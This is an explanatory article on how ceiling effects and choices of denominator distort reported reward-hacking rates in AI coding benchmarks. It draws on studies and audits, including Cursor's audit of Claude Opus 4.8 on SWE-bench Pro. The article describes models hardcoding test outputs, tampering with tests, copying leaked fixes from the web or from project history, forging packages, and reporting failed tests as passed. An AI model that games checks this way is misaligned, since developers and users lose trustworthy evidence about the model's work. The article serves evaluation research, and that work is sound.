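# Ceiling effects that hide reward hacking in coding evaluations

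## Reward hacking, coding tests and ceiling effects

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a test or the environment it runs in instead of doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward only roughly captures what the developers want, so training also strengthens behavior that earns the reward without doing what they intended. Researchers now also use the term, along with "cheating", when models that have finished training do the same thing during an evaluation.

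Evaluators who look for this behavior in programming tasks often report a hacking rate, the share of runs in which they observed hacking. A low rate may reflect easy tasks rather than a reluctance to cheat, a kind of problem statisticians call a ceiling effect. A model that can do nearly all of the tasks properly has few occasions to cheat, so its rate will be low even if it cheats readily whenever it gets stuck.

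### How a coding evaluation works

SWE-bench Verified was for years a standard benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) in this area. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains where the benchmark's 500 tasks came from. The original SWE-bench used problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model the written description of a problem and the project's code as it stood just before the fix. The model has to write a change that solves the problem.

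A computer then grades the change by running two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, and catch changes that break something else. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

The model never sees these tests, so they are called hidden tests. Visible tests are tests the model can read and run while it works, such as those already in the project or examples that come with the task. Hiding the tests makes it harder for code that merely looks right to pass. Still, even a hidden test suite is a finite list of checks, used as a proxy for the broader question of whether the software now works.

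A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. To let it work on a codebase, evaluators wrap it in ordinary software, which *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) calls the harness. The harness sends the task to the model, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record of everything so far, and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the harness takes that reply as the final answer. The model and the harness together are an agent, and one attempt at a task from start to finish is a run.

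In the runs behind Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, the model has only a command line inside an isolated container, and the top-ranked model took about ten minutes and cost about $1.29 per task. A command line is enough to do the engineering honestly, but also to do most of the things that count as hacking.

### What hacking looks like

Suppose a model must write a function that sorts lists, and the visible tests try the function on three lists. The model could write a function that recognizes those three lists and returns stored answers, which programmers call hardcoding the expected outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classifies this as overfitting to visible tests, and lists it alongside changing the tests themselves (weakening a check, skipping it, or editing the recorded correct answer) and tampering with the software that runs the evaluation.

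A model can also look up the answer. Benchmark tasks often come from real projects, so the original fix is usually public, and a careless setup may leave a copy in the project's stored history. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched the center's old transcripts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, they report finding models that consulted newer versions of the code they were meant to fix. They call this "solution contamination" and use "grader gaming" for tricks that exploit the scoring, such as switching off a check or hardcoding.

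None of this requires a view about what the model intended. NIST, the US standards institute that houses the center, takes the evaluator's intent as the yardstick: a solution counts as cheating if the evaluation did not mean to allow it, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise applies the label without necessarily implying deception. The boundary can still be awkward. Gui, for example, treats a model that reproduces a fix from memory as working honestly, because the knowledge was in the model before the run began. (Such memories make a task easier, and so feed the ceiling effect.)

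On hard tasks, reward hacking can largely determine the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

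### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when most results on a test are at or near the best possible score, so the test can't show differences above that point. Suppose every child in a class gets full marks on a multiplication tables test. The teacher learns that they all know their tables, but not who is best at mathematics, because a child who does algebra at home gets the same score as one who only just managed full marks. If she gave the class a university exam instead, there would be a floor effect, where every child gets zero and she again can't tell them apart.

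Researchers who build rating scales for patients or students check for both ceiling and floor effects. By a common rule of thumb, a scale has a ceiling or floor effect when more than 15% of people get the highest or lowest possible score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies this rule to a scale for hospital patients, though the 15% cutoff is only a convention.

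AI researchers usually talk about saturation rather than ceiling effects. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. By their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined had high or very high saturation. They point out that saturation is not necessarily bad, because on a good test it can mean that the models have mastered the skill.

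But suppose the teacher also wants to know which children copy from a neighbor when they are stuck. She watches closely throughout the multiplication test and sees no copying. She learns very little from this, because nobody was stuck. With marks at the ceiling, even children who copy when stuck had no reason to do so. The marks are genuine and are good evidence that the pupils can multiply, but they provide almost no evidence about what the pupils do when they lack a skill.

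### One model, two hacking rates

A hypothetical model hacks 30% of the tasks it cannot solve honestly and none of the tasks it can. If it can solve 95% of the 500 tasks in an evaluation, that leaves 25 it might hack. It hacks 30% of those, or seven or eight, so its hacking rate over the whole evaluation is 1.5%.

Give the same model 500 harder tasks, of which it can solve half. Now it gets stuck on 250 and hacks 75, for a rate of 15%. The reported rate has gone up tenfold and the model has not changed in any way. (The general formula, which also allows for hacking on tasks the model could have solved, comes later.)

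Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. A second model that can solve 98% of the easier set, but hacks 60% of the tasks it cannot solve, would show a hacking rate of 1.2%. It would look slightly more honest than the first model, though it is twice as likely to cheat on a task it cannot solve.

Gui gives some reason to think that models cheat mainly when they are stuck. The study ran coding models three times on each of 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the real fixes from the project histories. Nearly every model still searched for the fixes. Models typically made an honest attempt first and started searching when it stalled. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and searches were rare on easier ones. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and Gui selected them for being challenging, so "easier" is relative here. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*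 (2026) similarly found that some models that never hacked its standard tasks did hack harder variants. AISI also saw this by accident when a misconfigured cybersecurity task turned out to be impossible, and the model under test tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

Task difficulty clearly does not fully explain cheating, though. If models cheated only when they could not find an honest solution, and all did so equally readily, stronger models should cheat less on any given set of tasks. AISI found no clear trend of this kind in its cybersecurity evaluations, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a lot, not just how capable the model is. So models probably do differ in how readily they cheat, and a hacking rate from easy tasks cannot show that difference.

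### The observed rate, the tendency and the rate in use

How often a model hacked in a test, how often it hacks in general, and how often it will hack when we use it are different quantities that are easy to confuse. If a model hacked 1.5% of test runs, that doesn't establish that it rarely hacks in general or that it will rarely hack for us.

The observed rate is the number of cheating cases counted in a particular evaluation, divided by the number of runs. It depends on the tasks and the instructions. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of tasks can both shift the rate of cheating it observes. The rate also depends on how much cheating the evaluators detect. AISI used another AI model to search its transcripts for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss cases.

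The tendency is what the model does in a given situation. In the example, it is the 30% rate on tasks the model cannot solve and the 0% rate on tasks it can. An evaluation can estimate a tendency only if the situation comes up often enough, and 25 tasks is not many. A collection of striking incidents cannot provide an estimate either. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, regard METR's earlier reports of models exploiting their tests as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behavior is.

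The rate in use is the share of real jobs in which the model will hack. Suppose the example model could not honestly complete 40% of the jobs a company gives it. If the tendency carries over unchanged, the company should expect hacking in 12% of jobs, eight times the rate in the easy evaluation.

The cheating rate in real use could be higher or lower than 12%. Real work often has no hidden tests to go after, and it may offer shortcuts that the evaluation did not. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test; METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. But none of these differences makes 1.5% a sensible default, because that number came from tasks on which the model hardly ever needed help. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where the work is difficult and success is hard to check, as in AI safety research. Those conditions are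 very different from an easy benchmark with automatic grading.

### Why this matters now

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. By September 1, Vals AI had scored Claude Opus 5 at 97% and seven models at 95% or above. It has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because the scores have saturated. A score of 97% leaves 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved.

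If the scores counted only genuine solutions, and each leading model hacked 30% of the tasks it could not solve, the hacking rate on this benchmark would have fallen from 5.7% to 0.9% in about six months. That would have looked like a great success for safety training, even though no model had become less likely to hack a task it could not solve.

Published cheating rates on this benchmark are very low. Hamin and Edelman found successful solution contamination in at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified transcripts they searched, and successful grader gaming in at least 0.2%. They reported these rates to help readers judge how much cheating inflated the scores, and the rates are useful for that. To infer how the same models behave when stuck, one would also need to know how many of the runs would have failed without cheating.

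Looking only at the remaining failures does not solve the problem, partly because there are so few and partly because the tasks are often flawed. When OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, it found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug properly and still fail. How models behave on such tasks may be a poor guide to how they behave on tasks that are difficult but fair.

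Newer benchmarks help for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

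## What a hacking rate counts

In the examples so far, the hacking rate is the number of hacked runs divided by the number of all runs. Published rates often use a different denominator, and researchers disagree about which behavior counts as hacking, so a rate of 0.2% in one paper and 40% in another may describe models that behave similarly.

### Which runs go in the denominator

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on synthetic programming-contest problems. They then inspected 700 runs by hand, four on each of 175 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Sixty runs contained a hacking pattern. In 56 of them the program had stored answers for the sample cases, and in the other four it output a constant or a similarly empty guess.

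The 60 runs with stored answers were 8.6% of all 700 runs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution, so its stored answers made no difference. The hacking rate was therefore 0.18% among the 566 passing runs and 44% among the 134 failing runs.

Wu and colleagues rightly conclude from the 0.18% that hacking contributed almost nothing to their results. The 44% is closer to what the model does when it is stuck. (The EvilGenie benchmark, which comes up later, also turned up hacks in failing runs.)

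The 44% is uncertain because it depends on 566 of 700 runs having passed, a pass rate of 81%. The paper's main results on the same version of LiveCodeBench are 56% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, and the paper does not explain the difference. At those lower pass rates, the 59 hacks would make up 19% to 23% of the failing runs, still more than a hundred times the rate among passing runs.

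The benchmark gives no partial credit, so a hack that passes only some tests fails. The model probably produces such hacks because its reward in training was proportional to the share of tests passed, which meant a program that got a few cases right received some reward.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports its hacking rate as a share of the runs that pass the visible tests. The researchers trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so they could pass by changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers then checked whether hacking carried over to two ordinary benchmarks: HumanEval, which asks for short functions, and LeetCodeDataset, which needs more complex algorithms. They made up to three tests visible for each problem and hid the rest. Another AI model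 flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers.

They use this denominator because a run that fails the visible tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the tests, so it provides no evidence about hacking. If such runs counted, a model too weak to pass any tests would have a hacking rate of zero and would look honest. This is a good argument against comparing weak and strong models by hacks as a share of all runs. The filter would also keep most of the *X-Coder* hacks, because a program with stored answers to the sample cases presumably passes them. On that assumption, the *X-Coder* rate would be between 8% and 10%. The filter would, however, remove any attempt to cheat that fails the visible tests.

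### The lower rates on LeetCode

After reinforcement learning on the puzzle, all three models that Khalifa and colleagues tested hacked less on LeetCode than on HumanEval, the easier benchmark. The rate was 41% on HumanEval and 10% on LeetCode for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 38% and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 17% and 10% for Qwen3-8B. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, the rates should have been higher on LeetCode. The researchers' explanation is that hacking is harder to carry out successfully on harder problems.

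The unusual denominator, which includes only runs that pass the visible tests, should make the rate higher on the hard benchmark, the opposite of the observed difference. Suppose 10 runs in 100 hack their way past the visible tests on both benchmarks. If another 80 runs pass without hacking on the easy benchmark, the rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. If only 30 do on the hard one, the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, with the same number of hacks.

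The real drop is therefore probably larger than it looks. A rate of 41% means about 69 hacks for every 100 other solutions that pass the visible tests, and a rate of 10% means about 11. Successful hacks by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were at least six times rarer on LeetCode than on HumanEval, unless honest solutions passed the visible tests more often on LeetCode, which would be surprising. The drop for Qwen3-8B is much less certain. The AI monitor disagreed with human annotators on 16% of that model's HumanEval solutions and 9% of its LeetCode solutions, and errors of that size could explain the fall from 17% to 10%.

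The cause is hard to find because failed hacks are left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The models may have tried to cheat less often on LeetCode, or they may have tried just as often but written programs that failed even the visible tests. The researchers' explanation depends on the second possibility, which is plausible for some tricks but not others. Storing the answers to three visible tests should be about equally easy on any problem, since the tests give the answers. Returning a constant only works when the visible tests all expect the same answer, as in one HumanEval problem where both tests expected 1. Counting all attempts, including the failed ones, would show which explanation is right.

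These models are also a poor guide to how ordinary models respond to difficulty, because their training had just rewarded cheating. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked the number puzzle in 96% of runs.

### What goes in the numerator

Because Gui had removed the real fixes, a count of successful hacks would have been zero for every model. Gui counted attempts instead.

Evaluators even have to define what counts as an attempt. Gui counted a model as hacking when it searched later versions of the project for the fix, read the version-control system's raw storage, or scanned the rest of the machine. A routine command that lists the whole project history counted as honest work, even if the output included later changes, because engineers use such commands all the time. A stricter evaluator could report a higher rate from the same transcripts.

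The hacking rubric in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding model, labels hacking "present" if the model attempted it and "effective" if the attempt could plausibly have changed the score. If a model weakens a hidden test but the grader later overwrites the edited file, the hacking is present but not effective. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used an AI judge to give each of 1,300 runs on 20 very long software tasks a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. Turning these scores into a single hacking rate requires a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3, a model that opens the solution file and then does the work itself counts as a hacker.

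Evaluators also have to keep ordinary bugs out of the count, because a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may simply be wrong. For example, Khalifa and colleagues did not count a LeetCode solution as hacking when it used a sensible general method but missed one boundary condition.

A hacking rate also depends on how much a "run" includes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants detectable shortcuts in games and has the model play one or more games in a row while remembering the earlier ones. It counts the whole sequence as hacked if the model used a shortcut in any game. If a model had a 5% chance of hacking each game, independently, its rate over sequences of ten games would be about 40%. The paper counts this way because hacking often starts only after the model has played for a while, but the resulting rate can't be compared with a rate per task.

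The same paper reports a hack-free win rate, the share of games won among those without a hack. This rate overstates the model's ability to win without hacking if the model hacks when it is losing, because the games without a hack are then mostly the easy ones. Sealed runs, in which the evaluator has closed the known shortcuts, avoid this problem.

### Cursor's audit

As an alternative to reading transcripts, an evaluator can run the model again with the shortcuts sealed off and see how far its score falls. *GameLogicBench* (2026) did this for coding tasks taken from public projects. Four of the five model setups retrieved the original source code when they had internet access, and all four scored higher with access than without.

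The size of such a gap is a poor measure of how often a model hacks. A good example comes from Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit of 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, at the model's highest effort setting, Max. An AI auditor read each run without seeing whether it had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix. It concluded that the model had done so in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the project's stored history.

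Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model retrieved the fix and passed in about 55 of every 100 runs (63% of 87.1%). Closing the shortcuts removed only 14 passes per 100 runs, so the model would apparently have passed the other 41 anyway. The score gap alone would therefore underestimate successful hacking by a factor of four.

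The same numbers suggest that Opus 4.8 used this kind of shortcut about as often when it didn't need to as when it did, which is evidence against the idea that models cheat mainly when they are stuck. If it could honestly pass 73 tasks in 100 and retrieved the fix on 41 of those, it hacked 56% of the tasks it could have passed honestly. Of the other 27, it hacked and passed 14, or 52%, and counting retrievals that still failed would raise that figure. Looking up a fix is quick, and a model with internet access may do it before finding out whether the task is hard. Gui's models, by contrast, usually started searching only after an honest attempt had stalled.

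This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The audited runs are typical of the runs behind the 87.1%.
- Closing the shortcuts changed the outcome only on tasks where the model had retrieved the fix, apart from chance differences that cancel out. If the model also lost honest help, such as online documentation, then hacking accounts for less than 14 points and even more of the hacks were unnecessary.
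- The model had no other way to get the fixes. If it did, its honest score is below 73% and more of the hacks were necessary.
- The auditor was right. If it flagged runs in which the model looked at the project's website but worked out the fix itself, 55 is too high.

Cursor also has a commercial interest. It sells its own model, Composer 2.5, which scores within a point of Opus 4.8 Max on Cursor's in-house benchmark at about a fourteenth of the cost per task. Jain's post recommends benchmarks built from private code and gives Cursor's as an example. But the post also reports a result unfavorable to Composer 2.5, which lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor closed the shortcuts, more than any other model in the study. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) independently documents a run in which Opus 4.8 copied a SWE-bench Pro solution from the public project. This confirms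 that the behavior occurs, but not how often.

The 63% probably depends a good deal on Cursor's setup. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Pro score of 69.2% for Opus 4.8, much closer to Cursor's sealed result than to its open one. Jain also notes that the model tried to hack more often when Cursor's prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

Jain concludes that hacking is far more common in newer models, partly because the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor closed the shortcuts. That may well be true, but the small drop alone doesn't establish it. Opus 4.6 may have retrieved few fixes, or many that it didn't need. Counts like those Jain gives for Opus 4.8 Max would settle this for Opus 4.6.

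### Score gaps near the ceiling

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar pattern while repairing the benchmark. A leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. So the model needed the copied answer on about a third of these tasks, compared with about a quarter in Cursor's data. Out of all 731 tasks, the model hacked and passed 48%, and 16% were tasks it solved only with access to GitHub.

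Dan and colleagues also cite a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Blocking leaks should not help a model, so the 15 new passes are probably mostly due to chance, and a similar number of the 186 new failures may be too. That leaves a net loss of about 170 passes, or 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

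The difference between a model's scores on the original benchmark and on V2 reflects changes to the tasks as well as any hacking, so it is not a measure of hacking. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of which had been rejecting correct solutions. Scores on V2 are therefore very high even though the shortcuts are closed. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

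At that level, a score gap is almost useless for measuring hacking. Closing the shortcuts can lower a model's score only on tasks it cannot solve honestly, so the expected gap can never exceed 100% minus the sealed score. For Opus 5 on V2, the limit is 0.6 points. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. The limit would be the same whether the model had copied the fix in none of those 25 runs, in all 25, or in all 642. Reading transcripts might at least reveal hacks on tasks the model could have solved honestly.

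Closing the shortcuts can also lead agents to find new ones. With the network closed, some agents that could not download a software package forged one instead. The forgeries passed when the grader ran in the agent's own workspace and failed when it ran in a clean copy. Scores from a restricted environment are therefore only as reliable as the restrictions, which cannot stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

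### Reasons for an observed zero

Suppose an evaluator reads every transcript and finds no hacking. The model may have declined to use a shortcut, but it may also have had none available, not known how to use one, or not needed one. It may have changed its behavior because it noticed it was being tested, or the evaluator may have missed a hack.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) shows how to separate a model's skill at using a shortcut from its inclination to use it. The paper tested models on SWE-bench Pro with and without the leaked project history. The leak made little difference to most models' scores. But when two Qwen models were explicitly told to inspect the history, they scored about 17 and 21 points higher than they did without the leak. These two models could clearly use the shortcut, and it helped on many tasks they had not otherwise solved. The instruction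 tests only skill, because a model that inspects the history when told to hasn't shown that it would do so unprompted.

Whether a model recognizes a test is harder to check. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.8 remarked on being evaluated more often than its recent predecessors did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often the model recognizes a test, and that monitors of its written reasoning miss whatever it doesn't write down. Models that recognize a test don't reliably behave well. Some of Gui's models realized that they were in a benchmark and kept trying to find the answer. In one of Cursor's runs, the model worked out that someone must already have fixed the bug, which prompted it to look for the fix.

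| Reason for the zero | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| No shortcut available | Ask a person, or a model with instructions to cheat, to raise the score dishonestly. If neither can, a zero count of successful hacks means nothing, but attempts can still show up, as they did for Gui. |
| No skill to use it | Tell the model to use the shortcut. If its score on tasks it cannot do honestly stays flat, it probably lacks the skill. |
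| No need | Measure the score in sealed runs. If it is close to 100%, the model was rarely stuck, and the evaluator should repeat the test on harder tasks. |
| Restraint | Check that the model had a shortcut, the skill and the need, then look for runs in which it noticed the shortcut, left it alone and reported that it had failed. |
| Recognition of the test | Compare runs that look like a test with runs that look like real work, at the same difficulty and with the same shortcuts. A lack of remarks about testing is not enough. |
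| Missed detection | Mix known hacks into the transcripts and count how many the detector finds, or plant shortcuts whose use the software can record, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. |

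## How task difficulty limits the hacking rate

A short formula shows how far easy tasks alone can lower a model's hacking rate, and for which models this effect matters.

### The formula

A model's honest solve rate on a task, s, is the share of many runs that would pass if no shortcut existed. The remaining share, 1 − s, would fail.

The model can hack in either kind of run. Let q0 be the probability that it hacks when honest work would fail, and q1 the probability that it hacks when honest work would succeed. (The digit is the number of honest passes the run would have produced.) Hacked runs of the failing kind then make up q0(1 − s) of the total, and hacked runs of the passing kind make up q1·s. Every hacked run is one or the other, so the hacking rate over all runs is

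h = q0(1 − s) + q1·s

For example, suppose s is 0.8, q0 is 0.3 and q1 is 0.05. Out of 100 runs, the model is stuck in 20 and hacks 6 of them. It could pass the other 80 honestly but hacks 4 of those anyway, for a hacking rate of 10%.

The formula also works for a whole evaluation if s is averaged over all tasks, q0 over all runs that would fail, and q1 over all runs that would pass. Most of the runs that would fail come from hard tasks, so q0 depends mostly on those tasks.

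Suppose the model never hacks a task it could do honestly, so q1 is zero and h = q0(1 − s). Since q0 is a probability, h can't exceed 1 − s. If the model can honestly pass 99% of the time, its hacking rate is at most 1%, even if it hacks every task it can't do honestly.

| Honest solve rate (s) | h if q0 = 0.1 | h if q0 = 0.3 | h if q0 = 0.9 | Highest possible h (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 45% | 50% |
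| 0.8 | 2% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1% |

Chance adds to the uncertainty at such low rates. In 500 runs at s = 0.99, a model gets stuck about five times. If its q0 is 0.3, there is about a one in six chance that it won't hack in any of those five runs.

### What happens if q1 is not zero

The same formula can be written as

h = q1 + (q0 − q1)(1 − s)

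As tasks get easier, 1 − s shrinks toward zero and h approaches q1. A very easy evaluation therefore measures how often the model hacks when it has no need to, but hides how much this rate differs from q0, the rate on tasks it can't do. If the model hacks equally often on tasks it can and can't do, an easy evaluation gives the correct hacking rate.

The ceiling argument therefore depends on q1 being well below q0. That is an empirical matter, which algebra cannot settle.

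Even a small q1 can account for most of the hacking on easy tasks. With s at 0.99, q0 at 30% and q1 at 1%, the hacking rate is 1.3%, which is above the limit that applies when q1 is zero. About three quarters of the hacks are unnecessary, even though the model is thirty times as likely to hack when stuck. Finding mostly unnecessary hacks on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't show that difficulty has no effect on how likely the model is to hack.

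The value of q1 also depends on what the evaluator counts as hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models with a flawed coding reward that accepted any program containing a particular keyword. They labeled a response as hacking only if it failed after they removed this loophole, so a correct program with a needless keyword didn't count. This rule is reasonable for their purpose of detecting answers that depend on a loophole, but it would lower q1 in an evaluation of how readily models cheat.

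Explanations of why models hack fall into roughly three groups, and they imply very different values of q1.

### Hacking as a last resort

Perhaps a model starts with honest work because the user asked for it, and looks for a shortcut only if that work fails. It would then rarely look for one on easy tasks, so q1 would be close to zero and the ceiling effect would be strong. With q0 at 30%, raising s from 0.5 to 0.99 would cut the hacking rate from 15% to 0.3%.

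Gui saw this order of events in transcripts. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the model. They had models write short stories, none involving hacking, about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the average difference in a model's internal activations between the two kinds of story as a measure of "task badness", which they could track while the model worked on something else.

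Qwen3.6-27B attempted coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. In runs where the model tampered with the tests, task badness rose over the ten turns before the tampering. It hardly changed in the other runs.

They then changed the activations directly. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. On another task, adding task badness raised the rate from 41% to 87%. (Subtracting a larger amount stopped the cheating altogether, but by then the model was often reporting failed tests as passed.)

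This is good evidence that the sense of a task going badly helps cause hacking, at least in Qwen. It bears only indirectly on q1, though, because honest work could not pass these tasks, so s was zero and the experiment changed only q0. Task badness was low in runs on solvable tasks, so a low q1 is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it.

Other models fit the pattern less well. On a set of programming problems with a forbidden answer function, GPT-OSS-20B showed high task badness in its hacked runs, but it was equally high in runs where the model failed honestly. When Gemma-4-31B worked on business assignments that a reviewer kept rejecting, most of the runs that copied a competitor's work opened the file containing it after at most one rejection, so copying was hardly a last resort. However, the instructions left it unclear whether opening the file was allowed.

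### Hacking as the cheaper route

A model may take a shortcut to a passing score even when it could solve the task honestly, if the shortcut looks like less work. Wang and colleagues base their detection method on this idea, and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses it to explain its results.

In one run from that benchmark, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers that the grader had left nearby and copied the answers in two steps. When the evaluator removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly, so it had hacked a task it was able to do.

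On this account, easier tasks reduce hacking only where they make honest work easier than the shortcut. Copying a published fix is easier than writing almost any fix, so q1 would stay high for that shortcut on all but trivial tasks. This would explain why, in Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes about as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. The ceiling effect would therefore be partial. For example, if q1 were 10% and q0 were 30%, raising s from 0.5 to 0.99 would lower the hacking rate from 20% to about 10%.

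*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It asked seven AI agents to build statistical models that predict values in a dataset. Each task had a planted flaw that let an agent score well on the public test without learning anything general. In two of the three tasks, the data contained a real pattern that honest work could find, yet agents hacked 82.5% and 72.5% of runs. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so honest work could do no better than chance, and agents hacked only 16.3% of runs.

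The experiment shows that models will hack when useful honest work is available, but it doesn't give a value for q1. If models hacked only as a last resort, we would expect the most hacking on the hopeless coin-flip task, but two features of the experiment complicate this comparison between tasks. First, agents were told to get the best score they could, with no pass mark, and on the two tasks with a real pattern the shortcut scored higher than any honest method, so even an agent with a good honest solution could gain by cheating. Second, agents often looked at the test answers on the coin-flip task, but the judges didn't count this as hacking if the final solution made no use of them.

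Hacking also fell as the dataset grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000 across the three tasks combined. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data made the honest pattern easier to find. Hacking did not decline on the task where it was most common, and they think the shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score there.

### Hacking as a habit

A model that often gained reward in training by editing tests might learn to edit them whenever a task has an editable test file, whether or not it needs to. Then q1 would be close to q0, and there would be little or no ceiling effect. If both were 30%, the model would hack 30% of runs on easy and hard tasks alike, as long as the tasks had editable test files.

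Training also affects how often models hack. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploit rates rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings, perhaps because so much of this training uses code.

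Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. They trained two copies of a model on logic puzzles that asked for the rule determining which trains go east. One copy's grader accepted any answer that labeled the given trains correctly, and that copy increasingly listed the trains by name instead of finding a rule. The other copy's grader also changed the trains' names, so that a list would fail, and that copy did not learn to list them.

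But a behavior that comes from training can depend on difficulty. When Helff and colleagues tested existing models on puzzles at 20 levels of complexity, they found 40 such shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Gui calls searching for the fix a "learned shortcut", though it usually began after an honest attempt had stalled. A model can learn to cheat when it is stuck. If the cue for the habit is a failing test, the habit account makes the same prediction as the last-resort account, and the ceiling effect is just as strong. The habit account undermines the ceiling argument only if the cue is also present when honest work is going well.

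One result is evidence about q0, though it looks like evidence for such a cue. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some of their highest exploit rates on easy programming problems, but they had made one test in each problem wrong, so a correct program would fail and an honest pass was impossible.

Difficulty may matter most while a model is learning to hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that, when no monitor intervened, every training run on a hard set of problems produced a model that hacked. With easier problems mixed in, only 60% of runs did. The paper attributes this to models being rewarded more often for honest work when they often succeed honestly. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking rose sharply in two of their models at about the point where honest performance stopped improving. In two others,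 the rise coincided with a drop in honest performance, which could as easily be a result of the hacking as a cause.

Models can even develop something like a habit of hacking within a single session. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. A model might therefore discover a shortcut when stuck and keep using it on games it could have won without it, so its q1 would be low at the start of the session and high by the end.

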